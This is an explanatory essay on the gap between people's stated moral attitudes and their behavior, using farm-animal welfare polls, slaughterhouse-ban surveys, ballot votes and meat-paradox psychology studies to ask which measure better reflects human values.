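# The Gap Between Stated Moral Attitudes and Actual Behavior as Evidence of Human Values

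## What is the gap, and why might it be evidence of human values?

The attitude-behavior gap is the difference between what a person's stated moral attitude calls for and what that person does. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1930s, first in connection with racial prejudice and later with health, voting, the environment and food. It also matters to economists and philosophers, because they try to say what people want or value, and where there is a gap, a person's words and conduct support different answers.

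A woman in Ohio might tell a pollster that factory farming is wrong, then buy factory-farmed chicken that evening, as she does most weeks. She would not be unusual. Scientific American's *Meet the Meat Paradox* cites a study in which 81 percent of Ohioans said that the well-being of farm animals matters as much to them as the well-being of pets. Only 3 to 5 percent of Americans are vegetarians, so most of the people who gave that answer must eat meat. That would be consistent with their answer if they bought it from farms that treat animals well, but factory farms supply most of the meat people buy.

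Dana's *stated attitude* is what she tells the pollster is right, wrong or worth supporting. Her purchase is evidence of a *revealed preference*, which is what an observer infers she wants from her choices at real prices and under real constraints. Her *reflective endorsement* is what she would approve of after thinking the matter through with good information, and nobody has observed it yet. The *cost of acting well* is everything she would give up by acting on her view, including money, taste, habit, effort and the goodwill of her family, who like chicken.

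Dana answered the poll in a few seconds, perhaps without ever having thought about how chickens live, so her purchase may not be a lapse from a considered judgment. In one psychological account, she retrieved an attitude from memory, and in another, she built one on the spot from whatever information came to mind. Glasman and Albarracín drew on both accounts in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (2006), which pooled the results of earlier experiments. They found that attitudes correlate more strongly with later behavior when they are easy to recall and stable over time. The correlation is also stronger when people are confident in their attitudes and have information relevant to the behavior. A quick telephone answer guarantees none of these conditions. If Dana built her attitude from a half-remembered film about hens, she may build another from the price label at the meat counter.

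There is no better reason to treat the purchase as a considered judgment. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) list five circumstances in which choices are likely to depart from normative preferences, which are those that represent a person's actual interests. The choice may be passive or complex, the chooser may have little personal experience, third parties may be marketing to her, or the costs and benefits may fall at different times. Their evidence comes from savings and investment, but several of these circumstances also apply at the meat counter. Dana passively picks up the usual brand, and the red barn on its label is marketing. Beshears and colleagues would still use behavior as evidence, combined with other things, including what people report wanting and what they want once they have good information.

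### Five readings of one purchase

Suppose the shop starts to stock chicken from birds that lived well, on the same shelf, at the same price and with the same taste. Dana can now act well without giving anything up. What she buys next depends on why she bought the other tray, and there are at least five possible explanations.

She may not have meant what she said. She may have condemned factory farming because that is what a decent person says to a stranger on the phone, and saying it required nothing of her. In that case, the new chicken does not especially appeal to her, and she will choose between the trays by brand or habit. She might reach for the kinder label if a neighbor is standing next to her, but she would not pay more for it when alone.

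Or she meant it, but that evening she cared more about a dinner that she could afford and her children would eat. In that case, she will switch if the prices are equal. She should switch even sooner, once the extra cost falls to the most she would pay for her concern, which could be five dollars or five cents. A switch at equal prices therefore shows that she cares, but is very little evidence of how much.

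Weakness of will looks much the same from outside. If Dana weighed things up, she thinks she bought the right tray, all things considered. If she was weak-willed, she thinks she bought the wrong one, and thought so even while buying it. In either case, she switches once she has no competing motive. But while acting well still costs more, a weak-willed Dana would welcome a commitment such as a standing order for the expensive chicken, whereas the other Dana would cancel it.

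Dana may also think that buying one tray changes nothing. If farms respond only to what millions of shoppers do, better treatment of chickens resembles what economists call a public good, a benefit that everyone receives whether or not they paid for it. Each person then has a reason to let others pay. Dana may be willing to pay her share if others pay theirs. She will take the better chicken when it costs nothing extra, since she no longer loses anything by going first. More tellingly, she would accept the full cost under a law that bound everybody. She could vote for such a law and still buy the cheap tray the next day without contradicting herself.

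Finally, the pollster may have measured something other than Dana's attitude to the purchase. She may have pictured caged hens or a company she dislikes, or she may only have been agreeing that cruelty is bad. If so, we can't infer from her answer what she will do when the cost disappears, because she wasn't answering about the chicken in this shop. Asking her specifically about buying that chicken should shrink the gap. Polls in which Americans say they would ban slaughterhouses raise the same doubt about what was measured.

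So if Dana switches at equal prices, that counts against insincerity, but it doesn't rule out high cost, weak will or waiting for others. More than one of these may also apply to the same person. The psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen built a model of action that allows for this, and Faunalytics' *Do Pro-Animal Attitudes Predict Animal-Friendly Behavior?* applies it to animal advocacy. In the model, a person's intention depends on her attitude to the specific act, whether she believes the act is normal among the people around her, and how much control she thinks she has. Obstacles can still stop her from acting on that intention. For example, an office worker who approves of recycling, and whose colleagues all recycle, may not bother if the bin is too far away.

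### From LaPiere's hotels to specific questions

In the oldest famous case of the gap, unlike in Dana's, people's words were worse than their conduct. Between 1930 and 1932 Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford University, travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time of strong prejudice against Chinese people. They stopped at 67 hotels, auto-camps and tourist homes and at 184 restaurants and cafes. Only one of the 251 places, an auto-camp, turned them away. Six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to ask whether the establishment would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. According to *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of lecture slides from Goethe University Frankfurt, 118 of the 128 places that replied said no, nine were unsure and one said yes. LaPiere also received replies from 128 places that the group had not visited, and 113 of those said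 no, so the visits probably did not turn the owners against Chinese guests.

LaPiere went in person because his earlier research had relied on what hotel managers said their policies were, rather than on what they did. In the 1920s he had asked people in France and England whether they would take a Black person into their homes, and had compared their answers with the hotels' stated policies. The two matched almost perfectly, at 78 and 77 percent in France and 19 and 20 percent in England.

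Critics have found many problems with the American study. The waiter or desk clerk who served the couple may not have been the owner who answered the letter. LaPiere, an educated white man, was usually present, although staff served the couple 31 times without him. The couple dressed well and spoke unaccented English, while an owner reading about "members of the Chinese race" could have imagined very different people. The letter also asked what the owner would do, so the reply was more a stated intention than an evaluation. Much of LaPiere's gap therefore probably arose because the question measured something other than attitudes toward the couple. Some of the rest seems to have arisen because refusing a polite couple in person means a scene and a lost sale, unlike writing "no" on a form.

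Textbooks often credit LaPiere with showing that attitudes do not influence behavior. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) call this a misreading in *Attitudes versus actions*. LaPiere defined an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so the owners' true attitude was the one they showed at the door, and the discrepancy was between that attitude and their questionnaire answers. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, goes further and argues that observers infer attitudes only from behavior, so it makes no sense to worry that the two don't match. This dismisses the problem a little too quickly. If behavior is the attitude, then Dana's purchase is her attitude to factory farming, and we can no longer ask whether cost kept her from acting on a different one.

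The broader challenge came in 1969, when the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies of attitudes and behavior on subjects from ethnic prejudice to jobs and breastfeeding. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Frymier and Nadler (2017) recount in *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors* that a few studies reached .60, but most of the correlations were quite low. The average was about .15, which means that differences in attitude accounted for roughly 2 percent of the differences in behavior. Wicker concluded that attitudes were more likely to be unrelated or only slightly related to behavior than closely related to it. Critics replied that most of the studies took place in artificial laboratory settings, and that voter surveys had found a close relationship between attitudes to candidates and votes.

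Later reviews found a stronger link between attitudes and behavior. Schuman and Johnson (1976), in *Attitudes and behavior*, found that most studies showed a positive relationship, but one too weak for survey answers to replace measuring behavior. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior*, pooled 88 studies and found that attitudes predicted later behavior substantially. Correlations were higher when researchers relied on people's own reports of their behavior. Self-reports about food can be unreliable. In American survey data that Scientific American cites, 27 percent of self-described vegetarians admitted to eating red meat.

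Glasman and Albarracín found a mean correlation of .52 between attitudes and behavior across 128 experimental conditions and 4,598 participants. That figure should not be applied to Dana, because they chose studies in which people formed new attitudes to unfamiliar things, nearly all of them in laboratories with college students. The object was a set of puzzles in 31 percent of the conditions and a proposed university exam in 46 percent. In 44 percent of the conditions, the researchers measured the behavior immediately after the attitude. The participants had no long-standing habit comparable to Dana's of eating the same food every week since childhood. Some sociologists distrust the whole approach. Jerolmack and Khan (2014) contend that self-reports explain little of what people do, because people work out meaning and action together, in particular situations.

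Probably the most useful product of the dispute was a rule about matching the question to the act. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, described both attitudes and behaviors by their action, target, context and time, and found strong relations only where at least the action and the target matched. A study of birth control by Davidson and Jaccard (1979) shows how large the effect can be. They asked 244 women for attitudes at four levels of detail and then recorded who used the contraceptive pill over the next two years. Frymier and Nadler give the correlations:

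| Attitude toward | Correlation with using the pill |
| --- | --- |
| Birth control | .083 |
| Birth control pills | .323 |
| Using birth control pills | .525 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | .572 |

"Factory farming is wrong" belongs near the top of such a table because it names a practice rather than an act of Dana's. Faunalytics draws the same conclusion about animal welfare in general: a person can favor it and still neither change diet nor give to an animal charity, because the person's attitude toward each of those acts is what predicts it. A general attitude does predict behavior across a whole domain, so it would be fairer to judge Dana's by a year of votes, donations, petitions and meals than by one tray.

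The extra accuracy comes with a loss of most of the moral content, though. If we ask Dana whether she approves of buying her usual chicken this week, she will probably say yes, and the gap disappears. But her answer now reflects the price, her habits and her children's tastes, so it reveals little about what she thinks of the farms.

Two people can also give the same answer but have different experience of the issue. During a housing shortage at Cornell University, Regan and Fazio (1977) surveyed freshmen who were sleeping on cots in dormitory lounges and freshmen in permanent rooms who had only read and talked about the problem. The two groups held similar attitudes, but the students on cots were more willing to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to the housing office. Most shoppers are like the students in permanent rooms, in that they know about chicken farming only from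 reading and talking about it.

### Predicting conduct and identifying values

All of this research is about which measure predicts future conduct, which is a separate question from which measure should count as a person's values. If a smoker has tried to quit six times, his past purchases predict whether he will smoke tomorrow better than his resolutions do, but few people would conclude that smoking is one of his values.

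Glasman and Albarracín report that attitudes predicted behavior better when people had received, or were led to think about, one-sided information than when they had considered both sides. If a person's real values were the attitudes that best predict her behavior, then hearing one side would bring her closer to them than hearing both. This conflicts with the view that values are what survives reflection.

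A considered judgment has the better claim to be called a value, but assuming that it must therefore guide behavior is the opposite mistake. Dana could conclude after a month of reading that factory farming is indefensible and still keep buying the chicken for thirty years.

The two questions overlap when prices, habits or alternatives change a great deal. Past purchases are good predictors while these stay roughly the same, but after a large change a forecaster has to know why Dana bought the chicken, and her considered judgment may then provide information that her past purchases don't. The gap therefore matters for forecasting a future that humans direct, including one in which advanced AI makes people enormously rich. If purchases are the better guide, people would spend most of that wealth on themselves and tolerate whatever suffering came with the things they wanted. If considered judgments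 are the better guide, much of today's harm would end once it cost little to avoid.

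## Do half of Americans want to ban slaughterhouses?

In October 2017 the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that researches attitudes to animals, asked 1,094 American adults whether they agreed with statements about food and farming. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017) reports that 47 percent supported a ban on slaughterhouses, 49 percent a ban on factory farming and 33 percent a ban on all animal farming. Nearly all Americans eat meat, so if people meant these answers, the gap between their attitudes and behavior is very large.

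The percentages leave out everyone who chose "no opinion", about 11 percent of respondents on the slaughterhouse question. Among all respondents, 42 or 43 percent supported the ban. So even at face value, the survey did not find a majority for closing slaughterhouses.

Some of the other answers are hard to reconcile with support for a ban. Of those with an opinion, 97 percent agreed that eating animals or being vegetarian is a personal choice, and that nobody has the right to tell them which to do. Almost everyone who supported the slaughterhouse ban must have agreed with this. Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that recommends animal charities, thought the results seemed contradictory and deserved more discussion. The personal-choice statement combines two claims, though, and someone could resent lectures about diet and still accept a law. But a law that closed every slaughterhouse would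 interfere with what people eat much more than a lecture does.

Similarly, 69 percent agreed that factory farming is one of the most important social issues in the world, while 58 percent agreed that farmers treat most of their animals well, so at least a quarter agreed with both. 75 percent believed that the meat, milk and eggs they buy usually come from humanely treated animals. Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* puts the share of American farmed animals on factory farms at 99 percent, so most of these shoppers are probably mistaken. Those who are mistaken won't notice a gap between their attitudes and their behavior, because they think the ban would close only other people's suppliers.

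Before the survey, the institute's researchers registered a range for each result that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing it. They expected between 15 and 42 percent to support banning slaughterhouses, and between 31 and 64 percent to support banning factory farming. Support for banning slaughterhouses was above their range, while support for banning factory farming fell in the middle of it.

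Later surveys found similar support for the slaughterhouse ban. Ladak and Anthis (2021), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey*, found that attitudes had stayed roughly stable between 2017 and 2020, though fewer people now considered animal farming one of the most important social issues. Among those with an opinion, 45 percent supported the ban in 2020 and 49 percent in 2021. The institute ran the survey again in 2023 and 2025, and Anthis and Ladak (2026), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025*, released the answers of all 7,165 participants.

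However, the later waves were direct replications, which repeat the original procedure, rather than conceptual replications, which test the same claim by another procedure. They make it very likely that a seventh wave would produce a similar number, but they do not show whether the people who agree with the statement want what it describes. Similarly, if a bathroom scale reads ten pounds too heavy, weighing yourself on it six times will not reveal the error.

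At least two biases could have pushed every wave in the same direction. One is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. It is strongest among people who are paying little attention, and in most of the experiments that *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reviews, the most educated respondents were the least prone to it. All three ban statements in 2017 began with "I support", so anyone agreeing out of habit counted as a supporter each time. Anthis avoided reversed statements because they might confuse people, but was unsure whether that was right. Later waves included one, "I oppose a ban on slaughterhouses", which appears in Our World in Data's *Bans on factory farming and slaughterhouses* (2026). Anyone who agrees with both this statement and its opposite is acquiescing.

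The other bias is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that other people will approve of. The institute tried to limit it by leaving its name off the survey and not mentioning advocacy. That may have helped, but people answered several questions about animal pain and their own discomfort with the food industry before the questions about bans, so they could probably guess what sort of organization was asking.

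### Asking the question differently

Bailey Norwood, an agricultural economist at Oklahoma State University, and his colleague Susan Murray wrote in *Food Demand Survey* (2018) that the slaughterhouse figure "frankly seemed outrageous", since more than 90 percent of Americans eat meat regularly. They repeated the questions almost exactly in their own monthly survey of at least 1,000 people, and 47 percent agreed with the ban. About 5.5 percent of the same sample said they were vegetarian or vegan.

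They then asked everyone who had agreed whether they knew that slaughterhouses are where livestock become meat, and that without slaughterhouses they could not eat meat. 27.1 percent said no. If we count all of them as opposed, support falls to about 34 percent.

That 34 percent is hard to interpret. Rethink Priorities' 2022 report *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* objects that it is easy to say you were aware all along, and embarrassing to say you weren't. A proper comprehension test would have a wrong answer that people could give without realizing it. Norwood and Murray also thought 34 percent was too high, because the earlier questions might have made people less pro-meat than usual. A survey that opened with "Meat is a healthy food" would probably have produced different answers. But some of the people who had misunderstood the ban might still have supported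 it once they understood it.

In 2019, Norwood ran a survey to test the suspicion that earlier questions had raised support for a ban. *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?* (Britton and Norwood, 2022) distinguishes an "ideal self", the person someone aspires to be, from a "common self", the person they are on most days. Someone who has just agreed that people should eat fewer animal foods may support a ban two questions later to avoid looking like a hypocrite. If this explains the 2017 result, people who see the ideal-self statements before the questions about bans should be more likely to support bans than people who see them after.

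Britton and Norwood took three ideal-self and three common-self statements from the 2017 survey, randomized which kind came first, and analyzed the answers of 2,354 people. They also asked about topics other than food, such as whether citizens have a moral duty to vote and whether the respondent always votes. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7. Britton and Norwood summarized the statements a person had already seen in a score that rose with each ideal-self statement and fell with each common-self one, giving more weight to recent statements. A one-standard-deviation increase in this score raised agreement with the common-self statements, which included the bans, by about 0.06 points.

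Even that small effect was probably not due to the ideal self. For some people, Britton and Norwood reversed the statements about everyday conduct, so that "I always vote" became "Sometimes I fail to vote". Someone keeping up an ideal self should disagree with the reversed version, while someone who has got used to agreeing should agree with it. The habit of agreeing had the larger effect, but it moved answers by less than 0.2 points, so the order of the questions can explain very little of the support for bans. They also found no general acquiescence on these non-food statements, which is somewhat reassuring. But people know whether they vote, and most have never considered whether to ban slaughterhouses, so acquiescence could still be larger on that question.

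Spelling out the consequences made more difference. About half of the sample saw longer statements, such as "I support a ban on slaughterhouses and will stop eating meat", and agreed with them less. In a rough tabulation of 1,528 answers, 26 percent agreed with the short statement and 18 percent with the long one. The longer version is a slightly unfair test because it adds a personal promise to a policy, so someone who would vote for the ban but keep eating meat until it passed has to disagree.

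The 26 percent is also far below the 47 percent in the earlier surveys, although the wording is identical. Much of that difference seems to come from the answer scale. In 2017, respondents had to lean one way or the other unless they said they had no opinion. Britton and Norwood offered a neutral midpoint, and 37 percent chose it. If we leave those people out, as Anthis left out "no opinion", support for the short statement is 42 percent, close to the original result. Many people seem to have no settled view on banning slaughterhouses and to lean towards a ban when there is no neutral option.

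Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises charities and funders, ran a more thorough conceptual replication. In its first experiment, 700 Americans read that some members of Congress were proposing to make slaughterhouses illegal. They also read a definition of a slaughterhouse and a short case for each side. Supporters said that killing animals is wrong and cannot be humane. Opponents said that people have a right to eat meat, that existing practices are humane and keep meat affordable, and that it is possible to prevent inhumane killing without a ban. Support was 20.4 percent. Half of the participants also had to explain their answers, and only 7.9 percent of that half supported the ban.

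With 350 people in each group, these estimates are rough. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from 11 to 35 percent without the explanation and from 4 to 14 percent with it. Before the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the population, the two figures were 16.5 and 11.5 percent, so having to explain oneself may matter much less than it appears to in the weighted results. A second survey of 2,698 people, all of whom had to explain their answers, is more reliable. In that survey, 15.7 percent were in favor and 67.7 percent were against. The 15.7 percent figure may still be a little high, since the question came in a long survey about rat poison that could have put people in a pro-animal mood.

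Because these surveys handled undecided people differently, it helps to work out the figures both ways:

| Survey and wording | Support among all respondents | Support among those who took a side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthis, short statement | 42–43% | 47% |
| Britton and Norwood, short statement | 26% | 42% |
| Britton and Norwood, "and will stop eating meat" | 18% | 24% |
| Rethink Priorities, arguments on both sides | 20% | 25% |
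| Rethink Priorities, arguments and explanation, larger sample | 16% | 19% |
| Rethink Priorities, arguments and explanation, smaller sample | 8% | 9% |

In the right-hand column, support is above 40 percent when people see only the short statement, and 25 percent or less whenever they are told what a ban would mean or hear an argument against it.

Anthis replied that no wording is objectively correct, and that the arguments in the Rethink Priorities question favored opponents of a ban. The Sentience Institute had also asked a question that included arguments. It told respondents that some people want to ban all animal farming and move to plant-based and cultured foods, to reduce harm to humans and animals, while others want to keep using animals to provide the conventional meat that consumers are used to. On a scale from 1 to 6, with 6 the strongest support for the ban, the average answer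 in 2021 was 4.12, above the midpoint of 3.5. Anthis also argued that simple wordings are closest to what readers imagine when they see a poll result, and that the original survey's finding of more support than almost anyone expected mattered more than explanations offered afterwards.

Anthis is right that the arguments matter. Most meat-eaters reject the claim that "it is wrong to kill animals", and a campaign for a ban would probably lead with something else. But the institute's wording favors a ban, since being used to conventional meat is a weak reason for keeping it. The institute also had people choose between animal farming and a transition to other foods, whereas the Rethink Priorities question offered no replacement for meat. The higher support may therefore mean that people would accept a ban if they had good substitutes, even if they reject one today. The two surveys differed in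 too many other ways to be sure.

### What happened at the ballot box

A ballot measure forces people to consider something closer to an actual policy, usually after months of campaigning on both sides. Voters have decided on several measures that went well beyond the usual welfare reforms:

| Vote | What the measure would have done | In favor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switzerland, September 2022 | Ended factory farming within 25 years by requiring at least the organic standards of 2018, for imports as well | 37% |
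| Sioux Falls, South Dakota, November 2022 | Stopped companies from building new slaughterhouses inside the city | 48% |
| Denver, Colorado, November 2024 | Closed slaughterhouses in the city from 2026, which in practice meant one lamb plant | 36% |
| Sonoma County, California, November 2024 | Phased out large confined-animal farms over three years | 15% |

All of the ballot measures failed. The closest vote, in Sioux Falls, is the least relevant because the dispute was about where to put a new pork plant. The group behind the measure said it had no objection to slaughterhouses outside the city limits. Some of the 48 percent who voted yes may have cared about the pigs, but disliking the smell and the trucks was reason enough to vote that way.

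Denver's ballot measure is the best comparison with the polls. Shoppers would have lost almost nothing if it had passed, because stores would still have sold meat from elsewhere. It should therefore have been more popular than a national ban, but 64 percent of voters in this very liberal city rejected it. Some may have opposed it without approving of slaughter, since the plant's workers would have lost their jobs and other plants could have killed the same lambs. Opponents also spent far more than supporters. Sonoma's measure threatened many more livelihoods, because farming is a large part of the local economy, and it did much worse.

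The Swiss measure was milder than a slaughterhouse ban because it allowed farmers to go on raising and killing animals, but tougher because it covered imports, so shoppers could not have avoided its effect on prices. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus had expected it to get more than the 37 percent of the vote it received, and the Sioux Falls measure to do worse than it did.

A vote in Oregon in November 2026 might have provided a stronger test. Initiative Petition 28 would have made hunting, fishing and intentionally injuring animals crimes by removing exemptions from the state's cruelty laws (Ballotpedia, 2026). Those exemptions also cover livestock slaughter, according to GearJunkie, an outdoor-sports news site. According to *Proposal to ban hunting, fishing in Oregon doesn’t make November ballot* (VanderHart, 2026), breeding cattle would also have become illegal. The campaign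 submitted 104,262 valid signatures and needed 117,173, so the measure never reached voters. Collecting that many signatures took committed supporters or a well-organized petition drive, but it doesn't show that the measure could have won.

These votes make it very hard to believe that almost half of Americans would vote for a ban that took meat out of their local shops. Voters have approved narrower measures, such as California's rules against selling eggs from caged hens, which still let people buy eggs. The votes don't give a national figure for support, because no state or country in the table voted on closing all of its slaughterhouses, and Denver and Sonoma are not typical of America.

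We can use the surveys to make a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from the question. If 43 percent of people support a slaughterhouse ban and 5.5 percent are vegetarian or vegan, then at least 37 percent eat meat but want to close slaughterhouses. If support is really 16 percent, as in the larger Rethink Priorities survey, that figure falls to about 10 percent, so the short question produced nearly three quarters of the apparent gap. Using the 20 percent from the smaller survey, the share is about three fifths. Both estimates assume that a considered answer about a ban is the right measure of the attitude, which Anthis would dispute.

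### What people object to

The remaining concern is mostly about how animals live. In 2025 Faunalytics asked Americans to rate standard farming practices from "very acceptable" to "very unacceptable". Depending on the practice, 71 to 85 percent found it unacceptable and 7 to 16 percent found it acceptable. Caging laying hens was the most unpopular at 85 percent, followed by crates for pregnant pigs and grinding up newborn male chicks, both at 84 percent. Republicans were less critical than Democrats, but on average every group rated the practices at least "somewhat unacceptable".

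Faunalytics is an advocacy research group and wanted the results for lawsuits. Many states exempt "commonly accepted" farming practices from their cruelty laws, so a poll showing that the public does not accept them could help a lawyer. People can also call a cage unacceptable without giving anything up, and may do so partly because it sounds decent. But the survey avoids the main problems with the slaughterhouse question. It names particular practices, which leaves less room for misunderstanding, and a tendency to agree with statements would not push answers toward either end of the scale. Sentient Media, a news site that covers animal farming, reports that the researchers called the survey "Opinions on Farming Practices" to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views.

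Slaughter practices drew somewhat less opposition than confinement. Gassing pigs drew the least, at 71 percent, while 77 percent opposed hanging live chickens in shackles for slaughter. This opposition may help explain the answers about slaughterhouses. If the word "slaughterhouse" makes people think of terrified or badly handled animals, a ban sounds like an end to cruelty. When people are told that a ban would also end the supply of meat, most want animals to be treated better and to keep eating meat. These two wishes are consistent, although acting on both would rule out most of the meat now on sale.

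Support for banning factory farming has held up better in polls. Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US* found 45 percent of Americans and 56 percent of Britons in favor. The American figure is close to the Sentience Institute's from 2017 once we count people with no opinion, even though Social Change Lab's survey let people say they were neutral. People who knew more about common practices were also more opposed to them. Learning about farms may have turned them against the practices, or people who already objected may have read more. Either way, misunderstanding doesn't easily explain this opposition, though it explains some of the support for banning slaughterhouses. In a 2023 poll by the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, 75 percent of Americans favored a ban on new factory farms, which would leave existing ones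 open.

Some of the concern also shows when people judge politicians. Faunalytics' *Political Animals?* describes an experiment in which American voters compared imaginary candidates with different farm policies. Voters found candidates more likable if they wanted stronger welfare rules and less likable if they wanted larger subsidies for meat companies. But candidates who proposed public investment in cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells and could supply without slaughter, won only 45 percent of the vote, while those who wanted to ban "lab-grown meat" won 54 percent.

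## How do people who care about animals go on eating them?

Confusing survey questions explain part of the gap. But most Americans object to the cages and crates that farms use to produce their food, and most of those who object still buy it. The *meat paradox* is psychologists' term for caring about animals while eating meat whose production harms them.

The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, a theory the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. People feel uncomfortable when they notice that their behavior contradicts their beliefs, and the discomfort motivates them to remove the contradiction. Dana could remove it by deciding that chickens don't matter, or by giving up chicken. She could also keep her belief and her diet and stop noticing the connection between them.

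Most people say they care about animals, yet at least 90 percent eat meat, according to *A Structured Literature Review of the Meat Paradox* (Gradidge, Zawisza and colleagues, 2021). The review covered 73 articles published up to May 2020 and identified several ways people reconcile the two. The most common, reported in 34 articles, was to deny that farm animals have qualities such as intelligence or the capacity for pain. In 31 articles, people justified meat as natural, normal, necessary or nice (some articles reported both strategies). In 19, people kept meat and animals apart in their minds or avoided the subject.

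### Keeping the animal out of sight

The way meat is named and sold makes it easier for shoppers to forget the animal. English speakers call the meat pork and beef rather than pig and cow, and supermarkets sell chicken without feathers, feet or a head. In Ecuador, meat is often served with the animal's head still attached, and in a study that Gradidge and colleagues cite, Ecuadorians mentally separated meat from animals less than Americans did.

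Some people learn the separation as children. Another study in the review looked at families that raised their own animals for food. Children often refused all meat when they first found out where it came from, until their parents persuaded them to eat it with respect or to eat only meat from a shop, which came from animals they had never met.

People do not seem to eat meat only because they forget the animal, since a reminder may not put them off. In *The suppression of moral engagement in consumer responses to animal slaughter*, Fonseca, De Groeve and colleagues (2026) showed each of 392 British meat eaters one picture, either of a chicken or pig bleeding during slaughter or of a drumstick or pork chop. The slaughter pictures had no direct effect on willingness to replace meat with something else, but they did have an indirect one. People who saw them perceived more harm in eating meat,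 and those who perceived more harm and thought they could prevent it were more willing to replace it. This effect was weaker among people who were strongly attached to meat. The experiment measured only what people said they were willing to do, not what they ate.

### Do meat eaters deny that animals have minds?

In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010), Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian gave people either dried beef or nuts to eat, then asked for their views on animals. Those who ate beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status. Eating beef also indirectly reduced their belief in the cow's mental states.

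The participants may have been excusing themselves for having just eaten beef, or they may have been inferring their attitudes from what they ate. According to the psychologist Daryl Bem, people work out their attitudes partly by observing their own behavior. Someone who has just eaten beef might therefore conclude that they don't mind much about cows, without feeling any discomfort or need for an excuse.

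In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) tried to identify the motive in three studies of Australian students. In the first, 63 students who ate meat rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities, including fear, pain and planning. The more mind they saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −.42) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (.80). This could be because people deny minds to the animals they eat, or because they prefer to eat animals with simpler minds, such as prawns.

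In the second study, 66 meat-eating students saw pictures of a cow and a sheep surrounded by grass. They read that the first animal would move to another paddock and spend most of its time grazing, and that the second would go to an abattoir and end up as meat in supermarkets. They rated both animals on fifteen mental capacities.

The third study is the most informative, because it varied whether people were about to eat meat. The 120 participants rated a cow or a sheep, did an unrelated task for about 20 minutes and then wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the shop. Some expected to taste the meat afterwards and others apples. Everyone wrote with a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples on the table, and then rated the other animal.

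Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat eaters and got similar results. The average ratings of mind, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| Experiment | First animal | Second animal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bastian and colleagues, second study | 4.30 (will graze) | 4.08 (will become meat) |
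| Jacobs and colleagues, same design | 4.81 (will graze) | 4.66 (will become meat) |
| Bastian and colleagues, third study, expecting meat | 4.31 | 4.03 |
| Bastian and colleagues, third study, expecting apples | 4.40 | 4.38 |

"Denial" is a strong word for changes this small. Even the lowest average is just above the middle of the scale, so participants still thought cows and sheep had minds. The score also combines fear and pain with capacities such as planning and hearing, so people could give an animal a lower score without thinking it suffers less.

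In both the second study and its replication, participants always rated the grazing animal first, so anything that made them less generous the second time would look like denial. The apple group's ratings hardly changed, which is some reassurance. But Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat the third study, the only one of the three that tests whether discomfort is the motive.

The evidence of discomfort in that study is fairly weak. People expecting meat did not report a significantly worse mood than people expecting apples. Bastian and colleagues reply that they measured mood after the ratings, when lowering the rating would already have relieved the discomfort. In support, they found that people who lowered their ratings more had fewer negative feelings, but the correlation was only −.19.

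When Jacobs and colleagues compared people instead of animals, the link between perceived mind and willingness to eat nearly disappeared (−.06). People who saw a lot of mind in animals were about as willing to eat them as people who saw little. Each person rated only eight randomly chosen animals, which would make any real relationship harder to detect. Still, many people seem to eat animals without first convincing themselves that animals lack minds.

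Piazza and Loughnan (2016), whose work Gradidge and colleagues describe, found better evidence of motivated thinking. People gave a fictional animal, or one they didn't normally eat, a higher moral status when they learned that it was intelligent. They didn't do the same for pigs. Some participants may already have known that pigs are intelligent, but if that doesn't explain the result, people seem to count intelligence when judging animals in general and make an exception for the ones they eat.

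People may not need to feel guilty to see food animals as less able to suffer. *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing of animals* (Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian, 2011) reports an experiment in which people read about an animal in a distant country. The descriptions varied in whether the animal was food, whether it died and whether humans were responsible. Only calling it food lowered its perceived capacity to suffer. The readers had played no part in the animal's fate, so they had little apparent reason to feel guilty. They may have learned to think of food as something that doesn't feel much.

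In *The 'me' in meat* (2021), Leach, Sutton and colleagues tested the role of guilt more directly. If meat eaters play down the moral problem to protect their self-image, people who feel good about themselves for some other reason should find the problem easier to admit. The researchers had British meat eaters write either about a time when their most important value had guided them or about why their least important value might matter to someone else. In the first two experiments, with 244 and 247 people, those who wrote about their most important value rated eating meat about 0.4 points more wrong on a seven-point scale.

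The third experiment, which was preregistered and had about 720 participants, found a difference of only 0.07 points. Across all three experiments, the effect was small and missed the strict threshold the researchers had set. The exercise never changed people's views of animal minds or of suffering in slaughterhouses. Writing about a value may boost self-image too little to produce a detectable effect. Even so, the idea that people think less of food animals to protect their self-image has much less support than the number of papers assuming it would suggest.

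### Justifying meat and avoiding information

People also defend meat openly. Piazza, Ruby and colleagues (2015), in *Rationalizing meat consumption*, asked American students and other adults why it was all right to eat meat. Between 83 and 91 percent of their reasons fell into four groups, the "4Ns": meat is natural, normal, necessary or nice. According to Lancaster University (2015), "necessary" was the most common. Typical answers were that humans are natural carnivores, that meat provides essential nutrients, that the person grew up eating it and that it's delicious.

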